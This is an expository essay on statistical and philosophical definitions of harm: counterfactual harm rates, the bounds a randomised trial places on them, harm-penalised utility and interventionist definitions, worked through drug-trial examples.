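# Measuring harm without counterfactuals: expected outcomes, stochastic dominance and other substitutes

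## Outcomes, defaults and what an experiment can show

A measure of harm is a rule for working out, from data, whether an action leaves people worse off and by how much. The action might be a drug, an operation or a recommendation from software. Most measures compare how a person fared with how the same person would have fared under another action, but nobody ever observes the second outcome. Some statisticians and computer scientists keep this comparison and work out how much harm is consistent with the data. Others want to replace it with quantities that an experiment can measure, such as the average outcome under each action, the share of people who end up below some threshold, or the average outcome of the worst-off tenth.

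### The counterfactual comparative account

Philosophers call the comparison the counterfactual comparative account of harm. It holds that an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off, on balance, had the action not taken place. Carlson (2018) argues against the account in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, but calls it probably the most widely held. Purshouse, in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, names Joel Feinberg as its most famous proponent. Counterfactual accounts still dominate, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh. Wingårdh objects that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the action nor true that the victim would not have been.

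The account concerns harm "on balance", meaning the overall result. In Carlson's example, someone who saves your life but breaks your leg in the process has probably benefited you overall, although the broken leg, taken by itself, is a harm.

The phrase "had the action not taken place" does not specify what would have happened instead. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, address this by choosing a default action against which to measure harm. When measuring the harm done by a medicine, the natural default is a placebo. For a negligent doctor, it is standard clinical practice. Where several treatments are available, Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, use the existing standard of care. Writers on harm disagree about which default to use, and the choice can change the verdict. In the example below, the default is no treatment.

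### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write the comparison down in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes that one person would have under each available action. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, introduce the idea with two heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and is dead five days later; without it he would have been alive. Hera receives a transplant and lives, and she would have lived without it too. So the transplant harmed Zeus and made no difference to Hera's survival. (Hernán and Robins suppose that divine revelation supplies the facts about what would have happened.)

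This makes sense only if each person has one definite outcome per action. For that, we must assume that Zeus's outcome does not depend on whether Hera gets a new heart, and that a transplant is the same treatment whichever surgeon performs it.

Y(1) is a person's outcome with treatment, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome under the default, where 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery. A person's response type is the pair of outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). With two actions and two outcomes, there are four types: people who recover either way, only with treatment, only without it, or not at all. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, use the older term "principal stratum" for a response type. Counterfactual harm occurs when Y(1) < Y(0), which here means that the person recovers only without treatment. The harm rate is the share of people for whom this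 is true.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the obstacle its usual name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: we cannot observe both potential outcomes on the same unit. We can be confident that flicking a light switch on and then off shows both outcomes only if we assume that the light behaves the same way from one moment to the next. Holland notes that this confidence would be undermined if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason. With a patient who has died, we cannot run a second trial as we can with the light.

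Holland's other way round the problem is to give up on the individual and ask about the average. The average of the differences between two quantities equals the difference between their averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The left side is the average effect, which involves both outcomes of the same person. Each term on the right involves only one outcome, so an investigator can learn the first term from one group of people and the second from another.

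### Outcome distributions and the joint distribution

A randomised experiment supplies the two sets of people. Because chance decides who gets the treatment, the recovery rate in the treated arm estimates the rate in the whole population if everyone were treated, and likewise for the control arm. Each arm therefore estimates an outcome distribution, the spread of outcomes over a population when everyone gets the same action. The joint distribution instead describes how often each combination of potential outcomes occurs in the same person. For two-valued outcomes, this is the share of each response type.

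A quantity is "identified" when enough data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Randomisation identifies the outcome distributions but not, in general, the joint distribution, which the harm rate depends on. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Position*, use this distinction to divide causal questions into two kinds. The first covers average effects and anything else an analyst can compute from the outcome distributions taken separately, and the second covers rates of harm and benefit.

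Hernán and Robins illustrate the difference with a small population, listing both potential outcomes for 20 members of Zeus's family. There would be 10 deaths whether all 20 received a transplant or none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them, including Zeus, and save six others. Of the remaining eight, four would die either way and four would live either way.

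In another family of 20, the same ten people might die with or without the transplant, so that it affects nobody. In a third, the transplant might kill ten people and save the other ten. All three families have ten deaths under each action, so a trial would give the same results in each, and recruiting more patients from families like these would not help. A trial can identify the average effect only because of the identity above, and it cannot identify most other summaries of the individual effects. For example, Hernán and Robins note that a trial identifies the difference between the variances of the two outcomes, but not the variance of the individual effects.

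### A trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider a treatment with which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% without it. The figures come from Mueller and Pearl (2022), who imagined a trial in *Personalized Decision Making* in which 490 of 1,000 men survived with a drug and 210 of 1,000 survived without it. Mueller and Pearl want doctors to use probabilities of benefit and harm. Dawid and Senn agree with them about the arithmetic but call that approach "dangerously misguided".

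Let h be the harm rate. The four response types then fill a two-by-two table.

| | Recovers without treatment | Does not recover without treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovers with treatment** | 0.21 − h | 0.28 + h | 0.49 |
| **Does not recover with treatment** | h | 0.51 − h | 0.51 |
| **Total** | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1 |

The treated arm of the trial gives the totals in the right-hand column, and the control arm gives those in the bottom row. The four shares inside the table are unknown. Each row and column has to add up to its total, so knowing one share would determine the other three, but the trial does not determine any of them.

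The table also yields the relation between the average effect and the rates of benefit and harm. Everyone who recovers with treatment either recovers both ways or benefits from it:

P(recovers with treatment) = P(recovers both ways) + P(benefit)

Everyone who recovers without treatment either recovers both ways or would suffer harm from it:

P(recovers without treatment) = P(recovers both ways) + P(harm)

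Subtract the second line from the first and the people who recover both ways drop out:

average effect = P(benefit) − P(harm)

Here that is 0.28 = (0.28 + h) − h. Sarvet and Stensrud credit the identity to a 1986 paper by Sander Greenland and James Robins. It means that, with recovery rates fixed at 49% and 21%, for every extra patient the treatment harms, there must be one extra patient it helps.

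Richens and colleagues prove a general version for any outcome that can be given a utility (a number for how good the outcome is for the person). The difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, with each gain and loss now weighted by its size. A small average effect can therefore result from large gains and losses that nearly cancel. In an example from Wu and Wang, five people gain 1 each and five others lose 0.8 each, so the average effect across the ten is 0.1.

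### How far the trial limits the harm rate

The trial results do limit h, because no share of patients can be negative. The lower left cell requires h to be at least 0, and the upper left cell requires it to be at most 0.21. The other two cells are never negative within this range, so they don't narrow it. Harm therefore lies between 0 and 0.21, and benefit, which is 0.28 + h, lies between 0.28 and 0.49.

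Both ends of the range are possible. A group of 100 patients could divide into response types as follows. The middle column assumes that a patient's two potential outcomes are statistically independent.

| Response type | Least harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 21 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 28 | 38.7 | 49 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 10.7 | 21 |
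| Recovers neither way | 51 | 40.3 | 30 |

In the first column, the treatment rescues 28 people and hurts no one. In the last, everyone who would have recovered unaided fails to recover because of the treatment, and 49 other people recover because of it. All three columns produce recovery rates of 49% with treatment and 21% without it. The trial therefore does not show that the drug "works for 28% of patients", which is true only in the first column. According to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), even a randomised trial does not identify the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions, a point that is commonly misunderstood.

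For any trial with two-valued outcomes, let p be the recovery rate with treatment and q the rate under the default. The same reasoning gives

max(0, q − p) ≤ P(harm) ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

max(0, p − q) ≤ P(benefit) ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

The treatment can harm only people who would recover without it but not with it, so the harm rate cannot exceed either the share who would recover without treatment or the share who would fail to recover with it. Sawant and Stensrud call such upper limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) calls the two-valued version the Fréchet–Boole bounds and traces it to George Boole in 1854.

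### When the bounds close

The gap between the upper and lower limits equals the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, which is 0.21 in the example. The gap vanishes only if one of these is zero, which means that one of the actions has a certain outcome. If nobody recovers without treatment, the treatment cannot prevent a recovery, and the harm rate is zero. If everybody recovers without treatment, every failure in the treated arm is a case of harm, and the harm rate is 1 − p. Dawid and Senn call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs", and few treatments worth a trial seem likely to meet the condition.

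Information about patients can narrow the interval without reducing it to a single value. Dawid and Senn apply the bounds separately within groups of patients who share some measured feature, then average the results. Suppose half the patients carry a genetic marker, and carriers recover 70% of the time with treatment and never without it. Non-carriers recover 28% of the time with treatment and 42% without. The overall rates are still 49% and 21%. Harm is zero among carriers and between 14% and 42% among non-carriers, so across all patients it is between 7% and 21%. The lower limit is now above zero because the treatment does worse than the default among non-carriers. The interval would shrink to a point only if one of the actions had a certain outcome in every group. Mueller and Pearl instead narrow the interval by adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug.

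The remaining option is to assume something about how the two potential outcomes are related. Wu and Wang review several such assumptions. Independence gives a harm rate of 10.7%, as in the middle column above, but there is little reason to believe it, since a patient strong enough to recover unaided is probably also more likely than average to recover with the drug. If the two outcomes are positively correlated, which Wu and Wang think is often reasonable, the harm rate is at most 10.7%. Monotonicity is the assumption that treatment never makes anyone worse off, so it gives a harm rate of zero whatever the size of the treatment effect. The trial results are consistent with monotonicity, but also with the drug making 21 in every 100 patients worse off.

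Estimating a harm rate from this trial therefore means accepting either a wide interval or an assumption that the trial cannot test. A measure built only from the outcome distributions needs neither. But it uses only the 49% and the 21%, so it gives the same score to a drug that hurts nobody and to one that prevents a fifth of its patients from recovering. Can such a measure serve as a measure of harm?

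## The case for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues argue that outcome distributions alone cannot measure harm, because two treatments can have the same outcome distribution while only one of them harms anyone. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die, as they would have without treatment. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

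### Two treatments with 80% survival

Treatment 1 cures 60 of every 100 patients who take it. Half of the other 40 survive anyway, so 80 survive in total. Treatment 2 also leaves 80 survivors. A trial would find an 80% survival rate for both drugs, against 50% without treatment, and so the same average effect of 0.3.

Richens and colleagues write that doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1. They cite no survey of doctors, but *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) accepts the claim while rejecting much of the accompanying analysis. The proposed explanation is that the deaths have different causes. The patients who die after treatment 1 all die of the disease and would have died of it untreated, whereas those who die after treatment 2 all die of the drug, and some of them would have recovered untreated.

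To count these people, Richens and colleagues suppose that an allergy causes the deaths from treatment 2, and that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to recover without treatment. Half of the 20 allergic patients would then have recovered if left untreated. So treatment 2 harms 10 patients in every 100, and treatment 1 harms nobody.

| Response type, per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
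|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50 | 40 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Recovers neither way | 20 | 10 |

The top two rows add up to 80 in both columns. Compared with treatment 1, treatment 2 rescues ten more people from the disease and kills ten who would have got over it.

### Expected harm and expected benefit

To turn this into a measure, Richens and colleagues need a utility for each outcome and a default action, here no treatment. Let U₁ be the utility a patient gets under the chosen action, and U₀ the utility that the same patient would have got under the default. Then

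expected harm = E[max(0, U₀ − U₁)]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U₁ − U₀)]

Taking the maximum with zero restricts harm to people who end up worse off, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, expected harm equals the harm rate. With a finer utility scale, it also reflects how much each person loses.

The definition also applies after the fact. On the assumptions above, a patient who died following treatment 2 had an even chance of recovering untreated, so the harm is 0.5. For a patient who survives, the harm is zero. Since 20% of patients die, the average harm across all patients given treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which matches the table. A patient who dies following treatment 1 had no chance of recovering untreated, so the harm is also zero.

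For any one patient, at least one of the two maxima is zero, and benefit minus harm is always U₁ − U₀. Averaging over patients gives the general identity that Richens and colleagues prove:

E[U₁] − E[U₀] = expected benefit − expected harm

For treatment 1 the right side is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1.

### Putting extra weight on harm

Someone who maximises expected utility responds only to the difference between benefit and harm. If a change of treatment raises both by the same amount, expected utility does not change. Switching from treatment 1 to treatment 2 raises both by 0.1, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the two treatments. They would still be indifferent if treatment 2 rescued 50 patients in every 100 and harmed 20.

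Richens and colleagues call a decision-maker harm averse if they will risk harm only for a comparatively greater benefit. They express this with a harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λh

where h is the harm and λ is a number, the harm aversion, that the decision-maker chooses. The default does no harm compared with itself, so an action's expected advantage over the default becomes

expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm

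Setting λ to zero gives ordinary expected utility. At λ = 2, the decision-maker wants three units of benefit for each unit of harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever the value of λ. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, which is lower than treatment 1's score for any positive λ. At λ = 2, it scores 0.6.

If treatment 2 is the only drug available, the penalty can lead to more deaths. The drug ties with no treatment at λ = 3 and scores worse than no treatment above that. A doctor with λ = 4 would withhold it and let 50 patients in every 100 die instead of 20, to avoid killing ten who would have recovered unaided. Richens and colleagues try even higher values, 10 and 100, when they apply the measure to doses of an antipsychotic drug.

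### Adjusting the scores instead

A hospital could get the same behaviour without counterfactuals by counting a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, then choosing the drug with the better average score. This works only as long as treatment 2 is the drug that causes the allergic reactions.

Richens and colleagues prove that no such scheme works in all circumstances. Their theorem covers every "factual" objective, meaning the average of a score that depends on the action, the patient's known features and the outcome. It requires at least two alternatives to the default, and a patient whose utility depends to some degree on the outcome and not on the choice of action alone. For any factual objective, there are then circumstances in which maximising it leads to a needlessly harmful choice: another action would have done less harm with no loss of expected utility. (They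 make a related complaint about penalising variance, using the example of an AI assistant that manages someone's investments.)

Suppose the two drugs swap roles, so that treatment 1 now kills a fifth of patients and treatment 2 either cures people or does nothing. Survival is still 80% with each drug and 50% with neither. Every average score is the same as before, so the hospital goes on choosing treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. New survival data would not help, because they would look like the old data. Harm-penalised utility does change when the drugs swap roles, and Richens and colleagues prove that maximising it never leads to a needlessly harmful choice if λ is positive.

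However, that guarantee assumes that the decision-maker knows the causal model. A hospital that adopted harm-penalised utility but knew only the survival rates could not detect the swap either. The theorems therefore show that avoiding this kind of harm requires information about the joint distribution, but they don't show where to get that information.

### What patients and doctors care about

Mueller and Pearl reach a similar position by thinking about individual patients. As Dawid and Senn summarise the view, a doctor would ideally treat exactly those patients who recover only with treatment. Treating patients the drug does not affect is wasteful, and treating those who recover only without it is harmful. Doctors don't know a patient's response type, so Mueller and Pearl turn to the probabilities of benefit and harm.

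In one of Mueller and Pearl's examples, 10% of patients die in each arm of a drug trial. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl grant that a policymaker may regard these two cases as equivalent. But suppose the drug also relieves pain temporarily. If it has no effect on survival, everyone would find it safe and desirable. If it saves some patients and kills others, Mueller and Pearl expect it to scare away patients who do not urgently need the relief, while patients in unbearable pain might take the gamble.

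It is less clear why the patients with milder pain should refuse. As Mueller and Pearl say, a patient cannot know which response type is theirs. In both stories, the patient has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug, and the drug relieves pain. Somebody who cares only about survival and comfort should take it in either case. To refuse, a patient has to think dying from the drug is worse than dying from the disease, which is the preference that λ expresses. Many people probably think this. Medicine has a similar principle, "first, do no harm", which Richens and colleagues read as putting the duty not to harm patients above the duty to benefit them.

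Mueller and Pearl also point to patients' beliefs about themselves. A patient may feel safe taking the drug because a relative recovered after taking it, or refuse it because a cousin died after taking it. If response types run in families, such patients have learned something about their own chances of survival, and they can act on it without giving harm any special weight. If the drug has no effect on anyone's survival, they learn nothing about the drug from the cousin's death. The joint distribution therefore affects whether family history is worth considering.

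Someone who counts every death alike also has a reason to want to know the harm rate. If doctors could identify the ten patients in every 100 whom treatment 2 harms, and leave them untreated, survival would rise from 80% to 90%. With treatment 1, no way of selecting patients could improve on 80%. Mueller and Pearl make this point about their own trial, in which selection could raise recovery from 49% to 70% if the harm rate is 21%, but not at all if it is zero. This seems the best argument for caring about response types, since it requires no view about whether some deaths are worse than others. But doctors can achieve the gain only if they find a marker that identifies the patients at risk.

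### Where the figure of 0.1 comes from

For both treatments, survival rates of 80% and 50% are consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 0.2. A doctor who had only the trial results could not rule out that treatment 1 is the one that harms people, because the two treatments differ only in the description of how they work.

Treatment 1 has a harm rate of zero because, as described, the drug either cures people or does nothing. The description of treatment 2 gives the number of patients the drug kills but not the number of them who would have recovered untreated, so the figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the allergy is independent of the ability to recover unaided. If the allergy instead affects 30% of the patients who would die untreated and 10% of those who would recover, one patient in five is still allergic and survival is still 80%, but the harm rate is 0.05. The harm rate can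 range from zero, if the allergy occurs only in patients who would have died untreated, to 0.2, if it occurs only in patients who would have recovered.

So a drug that kills a fifth of the people who take it could have the same harm rate as treatment 1, which kills nobody. Many doctors would presumably still prefer treatment 1, which suggests that their preference depends partly on whether the drug itself kills people, and not only on who would otherwise have lived.

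Beckers and colleagues' way of counting harm fits this better. On their analysis, treatment 2 harms all 20 of the patients it kills, because the drug caused each death even where the disease would have caused it anyway. Treatment 1 harms 16 patients in every 100, because Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every available alternative, and 80% of the 20 patients who die after taking treatment 1 would have survived with treatment 2 (this analysis also assumes independence). They object to using no treatment as the default, since a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Both analyses rank treatment 1 as less harmful, but people who agree completely about how the drugs work can still disagree about the amount of harm.

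A cautious doctor who doesn't know the mechanism could penalise the largest harm rate that the data allow. Richens and colleagues suggest using such upper limits when the causal model is unknown. Here the upper limit is 0.2 for both drugs, so the cautious doctor is indifferent between them, as is the expected-utility maximiser.

### What could reveal the harm rate

A test that identifies allergic patients before treatment would help most directly. Because allergic patients always die with treatment 2 and the rest always survive, the upper and lower limits on the harm rate are equal within each group. For allergic patients, the harm rate is the share who recover in the control arm, and for the others it is zero. A trial that recorded the test results would replace the independence assumption with a measurement. It would also show that the drug lowers the survival rate of allergic patients,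 so a doctor would then not need counterfactuals to know whom to leave untreated.

For many drugs, there may be no test that identifies a patient's response type. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, revive Dawid's doubt about response types, which he likened to an "imaginary can-opener". He argued that we cannot determine a patient's response type if it does not correspond to any real characteristic the patient has before treatment.

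Knowing how a drug works can sometimes justify monotonicity, the assumption that it harms nobody. Mueller and Pearl describe a way to check this assumption using records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. If the drug harms nobody, the overall survival rate among these patients, including those who didn't take it, must lie between the rates in the two arms of the trial. For either of the drugs above, that means between 50% and 80%. A rate of 85% would show that the drug harms at least 5% of patients, because some of those who avoided it and lived would have died if they had taken it. A rate inside the range is consistent with monotonicity but does not prove it.

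In extreme cases, combining the records with the trial results shows exactly how many patients the drug kills and how many it saves. Suppose that 10% of patients die in each arm of the trial, as before, but that everyone in the records, who chose freely whether to take the drug, survived. The patients who died in the treated arm must then be people who would have avoided the drug and lived, so the drug kills 10% of patients. By the same reasoning, it saves another 10%. This assumes that people fare the same on a drug whether they choose it or a trial assigns it to them, and that the trial and the records cover the same population. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that taking part in a trial can affect how patients respond, and that trials recruit selectively.

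Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, assume that treatment does not lower any patient's chance of recovery, which is a weaker assumption than monotonicity. The drug could still harm some patients, since a patient with a fair chance of recovery either way might not recover with the drug but would have recovered without it. Watson and Beckers take the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, and add an imaginary observational study in which 70% of patients take the drug and 42% of all patients recover.

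| Data and assumptions | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 21% |
| Trial and observational study | 0 to 16% |
| Both, if treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 0 to 11.5% |
| Both, if treatment harms nobody | 0 |

A doctor can use harm-penalised utility to choose between treating and not treating without knowing the exact harm rate. Benefit equals the average effect plus harm, so benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times harm whenever harm is below the average effect divided by λ. With an average effect of 28% and λ = 2, the threshold is 14%. The trial and the observational study together don't determine whether harm is below 14%. Under the weaker assumption it is, which favours treatment, but the data cannot confirm that assumption. They can only be used to check whether the 42% lies between 21% and 49%, the same check that Mueller and Pearl propose for monotonicity.

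## Harm as a lower expected outcome

In the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, Dawid and Senn would give everyone the treatment without asking how many people it harms. They would treat a patient whenever the average effect among people with the same measured features is positive, and here it is 28 percentage points. No other rule that uses the same information about patients would lead to more recoveries. If there were too few doses, they would first treat the patients with the largest average effect.

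Sarvet and Stensrud's definition of harm, which they call interventionist harm, corresponds to this rule. In their original article they say they promote neither this definition nor the counterfactual one, but in their later rejoinder to Mueller and Pearl they side with the sceptics about counterfactuals.

### The definition

As before, let U₁ be a patient's utility under the chosen treatment and U₀ the utility under the default. Sarvet and Stensrud require each utility to depend only on the treatment and the outcome that follows it, and never on what would have happened under a different treatment. Let x stand for the patient's relevant features. The treatment harms the patient if

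E[U₁ | X = x] < E[U₀ | X = x]

In words, people who share the patient's relevant features do worse on average under the treatment than under the default. The formula does not include the patient's own outcome.

A feature is relevant only if someone measured it in the patient before treatment and the investigator takes as known whether the average effect is positive or negative among people who have it. The investigator might know this from a large trial or from understanding the disease. A gene variant in the patient's file is not relevant if nobody knows whether the drug helps or hurts carriers. Sarvet and Stensrud use the largest set of measured features for which the investigator knows the sign of the effect, even if the size is unknown.

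### Why its holders prefer it

A randomised trial can estimate both sides of the inequality from the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients with features x. This requires no assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related within the same person.

Dawid and Senn's rule requires the trial to be informative about patients outside it, but they concede that trial patients are rarely representative. In the TARGET study of osteoarthritis drugs, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, but patients taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two halves of the study. Dawid and Senn argue that the sign of an average effect may still carry over to new patients when its size does not, and their rule uses only the sign.

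Dawid and Senn also argue against trying to guess a patient's response type. Suppose a trial shows that a drug's effect depends on a gene, but your patient hasn't been tested for it. If you work out the chance of recovery for each possible test result and average them, weighted by how common each result is, you get the overall recovery rate, which you could have used from the start. They treat response type as another unmeasured feature, and conclude that thinking about it adds nothing.

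This argument is right for a doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible, but it does not work against a harm-averse doctor. A harm-averse doctor's utility penalises harm, so its average depends on how many patients are of each response type, which the recovery rates do not determine. The argument therefore assumes that only outcomes matter, which the harm-averse doctor denies.

Dawid gives a more general reason in an interview with Vovk and Shafer (2023), *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*. He distinguishes hypothetical questions from counterfactual ones. "What will happen to this patient if I treat her?" is hypothetical, and a forecast can answer it. "What would have happened to the last patient if I had not treated him?" is counterfactual because we know he was treated, and Dawid thinks the answer has no bearing on the next patient.

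Sarvet and Stensrud add that people can check an interventionist policy against its results. A hospital can count its recoveries and compare them with those of a hospital that follows another rule. Counterfactual harm cannot be counted this way, because patients almost never learn their response type, even after treatment. But the check works only for groups, since one patient's recovery does not show whether treating that patient was harmful in the interventionist sense.

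### The standard-of-care argument

Finally, Sarvet and Stensrud argue from what medicine already counts as avoiding harm. They start with the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who treat "first, do no harm" as the principle of nonmaleficence. This principle forbids doctors to inflict harm or to impose risks of harm. When a treatment's result is uncertain, a doctor violates the principle by departing from the standard of due care.

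Medicine often accepts several standards of care for one disease. A new treatment can become one of them when trials comparing average outcomes show that it is "non-inferior" to the old one. Suppose the averages are equal but some patients would do worse on the new treatment. A doctor who prescribes it to one of these patients has still met the standard of care. If "do no harm" requires only meeting that standard, then "harm" in that phrase cannot mean counterfactual harm.

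The argument seems sound as an account of what doctors owe their patients, but it is weaker as an account of harm, because people usually accept that a careful doctor can harm someone. If a patient dies of an unforeseeable allergic reaction, we can say that the drug harmed the patient even though the doctor did nothing wrong. Medicine may also rely on averages simply because trials can measure them. Non-inferiority trials usually allow the new treatment to be slightly worse than the old one, within a margin fixed in advance. Doctors can therefore meet the standard of care with a treatment that is harmful even on the interventionist definition.

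It is also unclear how far to rely on the maxim. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that "first, do no harm" is not in the Hippocratic Oath. Following Cedric Smith, the post attributes the maxim to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. It quotes the physician Louis Lasagna, who thought that obeying the maxim literally would deny important therapy to everyone, and that doctors should balance possible gains against possible harm. Comparing averages is one way to do this, and counting each harm three times is another. The post reads the older Hippocratic advice, "to help, or at least to do no harm", as a commitment to each individual patient, but that commitment doesn't determine which utility a statistician should maximise.

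### Harms that the average misses, and harms that it invents

The average effect equals expected benefit minus expected harm, as Richens and colleagues proved. A treatment therefore counts as harmful under the interventionist definition only when the losses among similar patients outweigh the gains. The transplants in Zeus's family, which would kill six people and save six, do not count as harmful. The definition also does not distinguish between the two drugs with 80% survival, since each raises survival by 30 points. A patient who would have recovered untreated but dies of an allergic reaction to treatment 2 has suffered no harm under this definition.

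Under the interventionist definition, gains and losses cancel only among people with the same relevant features. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that could kidnap Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Five of the six people would survive instead of one, so the average outcome across all six would improve. But the hospital knows that Billy is healthy, and healthy people do much worse when surgeons remove their organs. The operation therefore harms Billy under this definition, though it would not if he matched the five patients on every measured feature.

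The definition can also count a patient as harmed by a treatment that cured them. In the earlier example with a genetic marker, 28% of non-carriers recover with treatment and 42% without it, so every non-carrier who takes the treatment counts as harmed. Yet 28 of every 100 treated non-carriers recover, and the trial is consistent with the treatment having cured all 28. In that case, another 42 would have recovered only without it.

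Mueller and Pearl object that this kind of analysis describes a sub-population resembling the patient, not the patient. It assigns everyone with the same measured features the same average effect, and so the same verdict. Defenders can reply that the definition assesses the decision to treat, and that giving this drug to a non-carrier was a bad decision even if the patient benefited. That is a good answer for a doctor choosing a treatment, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether the treatment left them worse off.

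### A verdict that changes with the measurements

Suppose doctors score patients with a chronic illness from 0 to 100 on how well they can carry out everyday tasks. In a large trial, patients average 50 points with standard care and 54 with a new drug. Anna takes the drug. Her doctor knows nothing else relevant about her, so her expected score is 4 points higher with the drug, and by this definition the drug does not harm her.

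The investigators then test stored blood samples and find that half the patients carry a marker. Carriers average 70 points with the drug, a gain of 20. Non-carriers average 38, a loss of 12. The overall effect is still (20 − 12)/2 = +4. Anna is a non-carrier, so the drug now harms her.

Half the carriers and half the non-carriers are under 60. Carriers gain 20 points at any age, but non-carriers gain 6 if they are under 60 and lose 30 if they are older. Anna is a 45-year-old non-carrier, so once her age is considered, the drug does not harm her after all.

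| What the doctor uses | People compared with Anna | Average effect | Does the drug harm Anna? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All patients | +4 | No |
| Marker | Non-carriers | −12 | Yes |
| Age | Patients under 60 | +13 | No |
| Marker and age | Non-carriers under 60 | +6 | No |

Anna's body and the drug she takes stay the same throughout. If she has a definite score under each treatment, the difference between those scores stays the same too. The verdict can change without anyone examining her again, since her marker result may already have been in her file when the investigators published the analysis that made it relevant.

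The table also shows a gap in the definition. Trial reports often give results for one feature at a time. Suppose this one reports effects by marker and by age, but not for the combination. Anna's doctor then knows that the drug lowers the average score of non-carriers and raises that of patients under 60, but not whether it lowers or raises the average score of non-carriers under 60. Sarvet and Stensrud tell the doctor to use the largest set of features for which the sign of the drug's average effect is known. Here two sets tie, with one feature each, and they give opposite answers.

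A doctor can still use this definition for advice, because advice should change when the evidence does, and a doctor who knows both features can do better for patients than one who knows only one. The probability of counterfactual harm also changes with the measured features. But it is difficult to call the result a fact about whether the drug harms Anna, because two doctors with different test results could give her the same pill on the same day and, by this definition, only one of them would be harming her.

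A case from the debate shows how much a verdict can change. Mueller and Pearl imagined records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug from the 49% and 21% trial. In these records, 70% of the men take the drug, and 70% recover both among those who take it and among those who don't. Sarvet and Stensrud use the man's own preference as a relevant feature in the following calculation.

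- The takers who recover make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all the men. In the trial, 49% of men recover when everyone gets the drug. That leaves no recoveries for the men who would have avoided it, so none of them recovers if treated.
- The avoiders who recover make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all the men. In the trial, 21% recover when nobody gets the drug. So none of the men who would have taken it recovers without it.

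The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 70 points among men who want it and lowers it by 70 points among men who don't. The average effect is still 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 70 = +28 points. For a man who doesn't want the drug, the assessment changes from no harm to very great harm once his doctor asks him what he wants. These results depend on the trial and the records covering the same kind of men, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible in practice.

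Anna's trial also shows a limit to Dawid and Senn's claim that the sign of an effect may carry over to new patients. The average effect is +4 because half the trial's patients are carriers. At a clinic where 70% of patients are non-carriers, it would be 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 12 = −2.4. The sign reverses once non-carriers make up more than 62.5% of patients. A clinic that cannot test for the marker could not foresee this from the overall result. The sign is most likely to carry over when the drug works in the same direction for nearly everyone, and in that case there is little hidden harm.

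### Recording the cause of death

One reply to the problem of the two drugs with equal survival is that a trial could record whether each patient died of the disease or of the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud's definition allows this because the cause of death is part of what happens after the treatment.

Let survival be worth 1, death from the disease 0, and death from the drug −k, where k > 0 is how much worse it is to die from the drug than from the disease.

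| Per 100 patients | Survive | Die of the disease | Die of the drug | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.8 − 0.2k |

Treatment 1 now scores higher for any positive k. Treatment 2 is therefore harmful in the interventionist sense if the default is treatment 1, but if the default is no treatment, it is harmful only when k is above 1.5. With Richens and colleagues' figures, this score equals the harm-penalised utility of treatment 2 when λ = 2k, so a large k can lead to more deaths, just as a large λ can.

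This scoring still works if the drugs swap roles, unlike a blanket penalty on deaths after treatment 2. If treatment 1 began to cause fatal allergic reactions, the scoring would count the new deaths as deaths from the drug, and treatment 1's score would fall.

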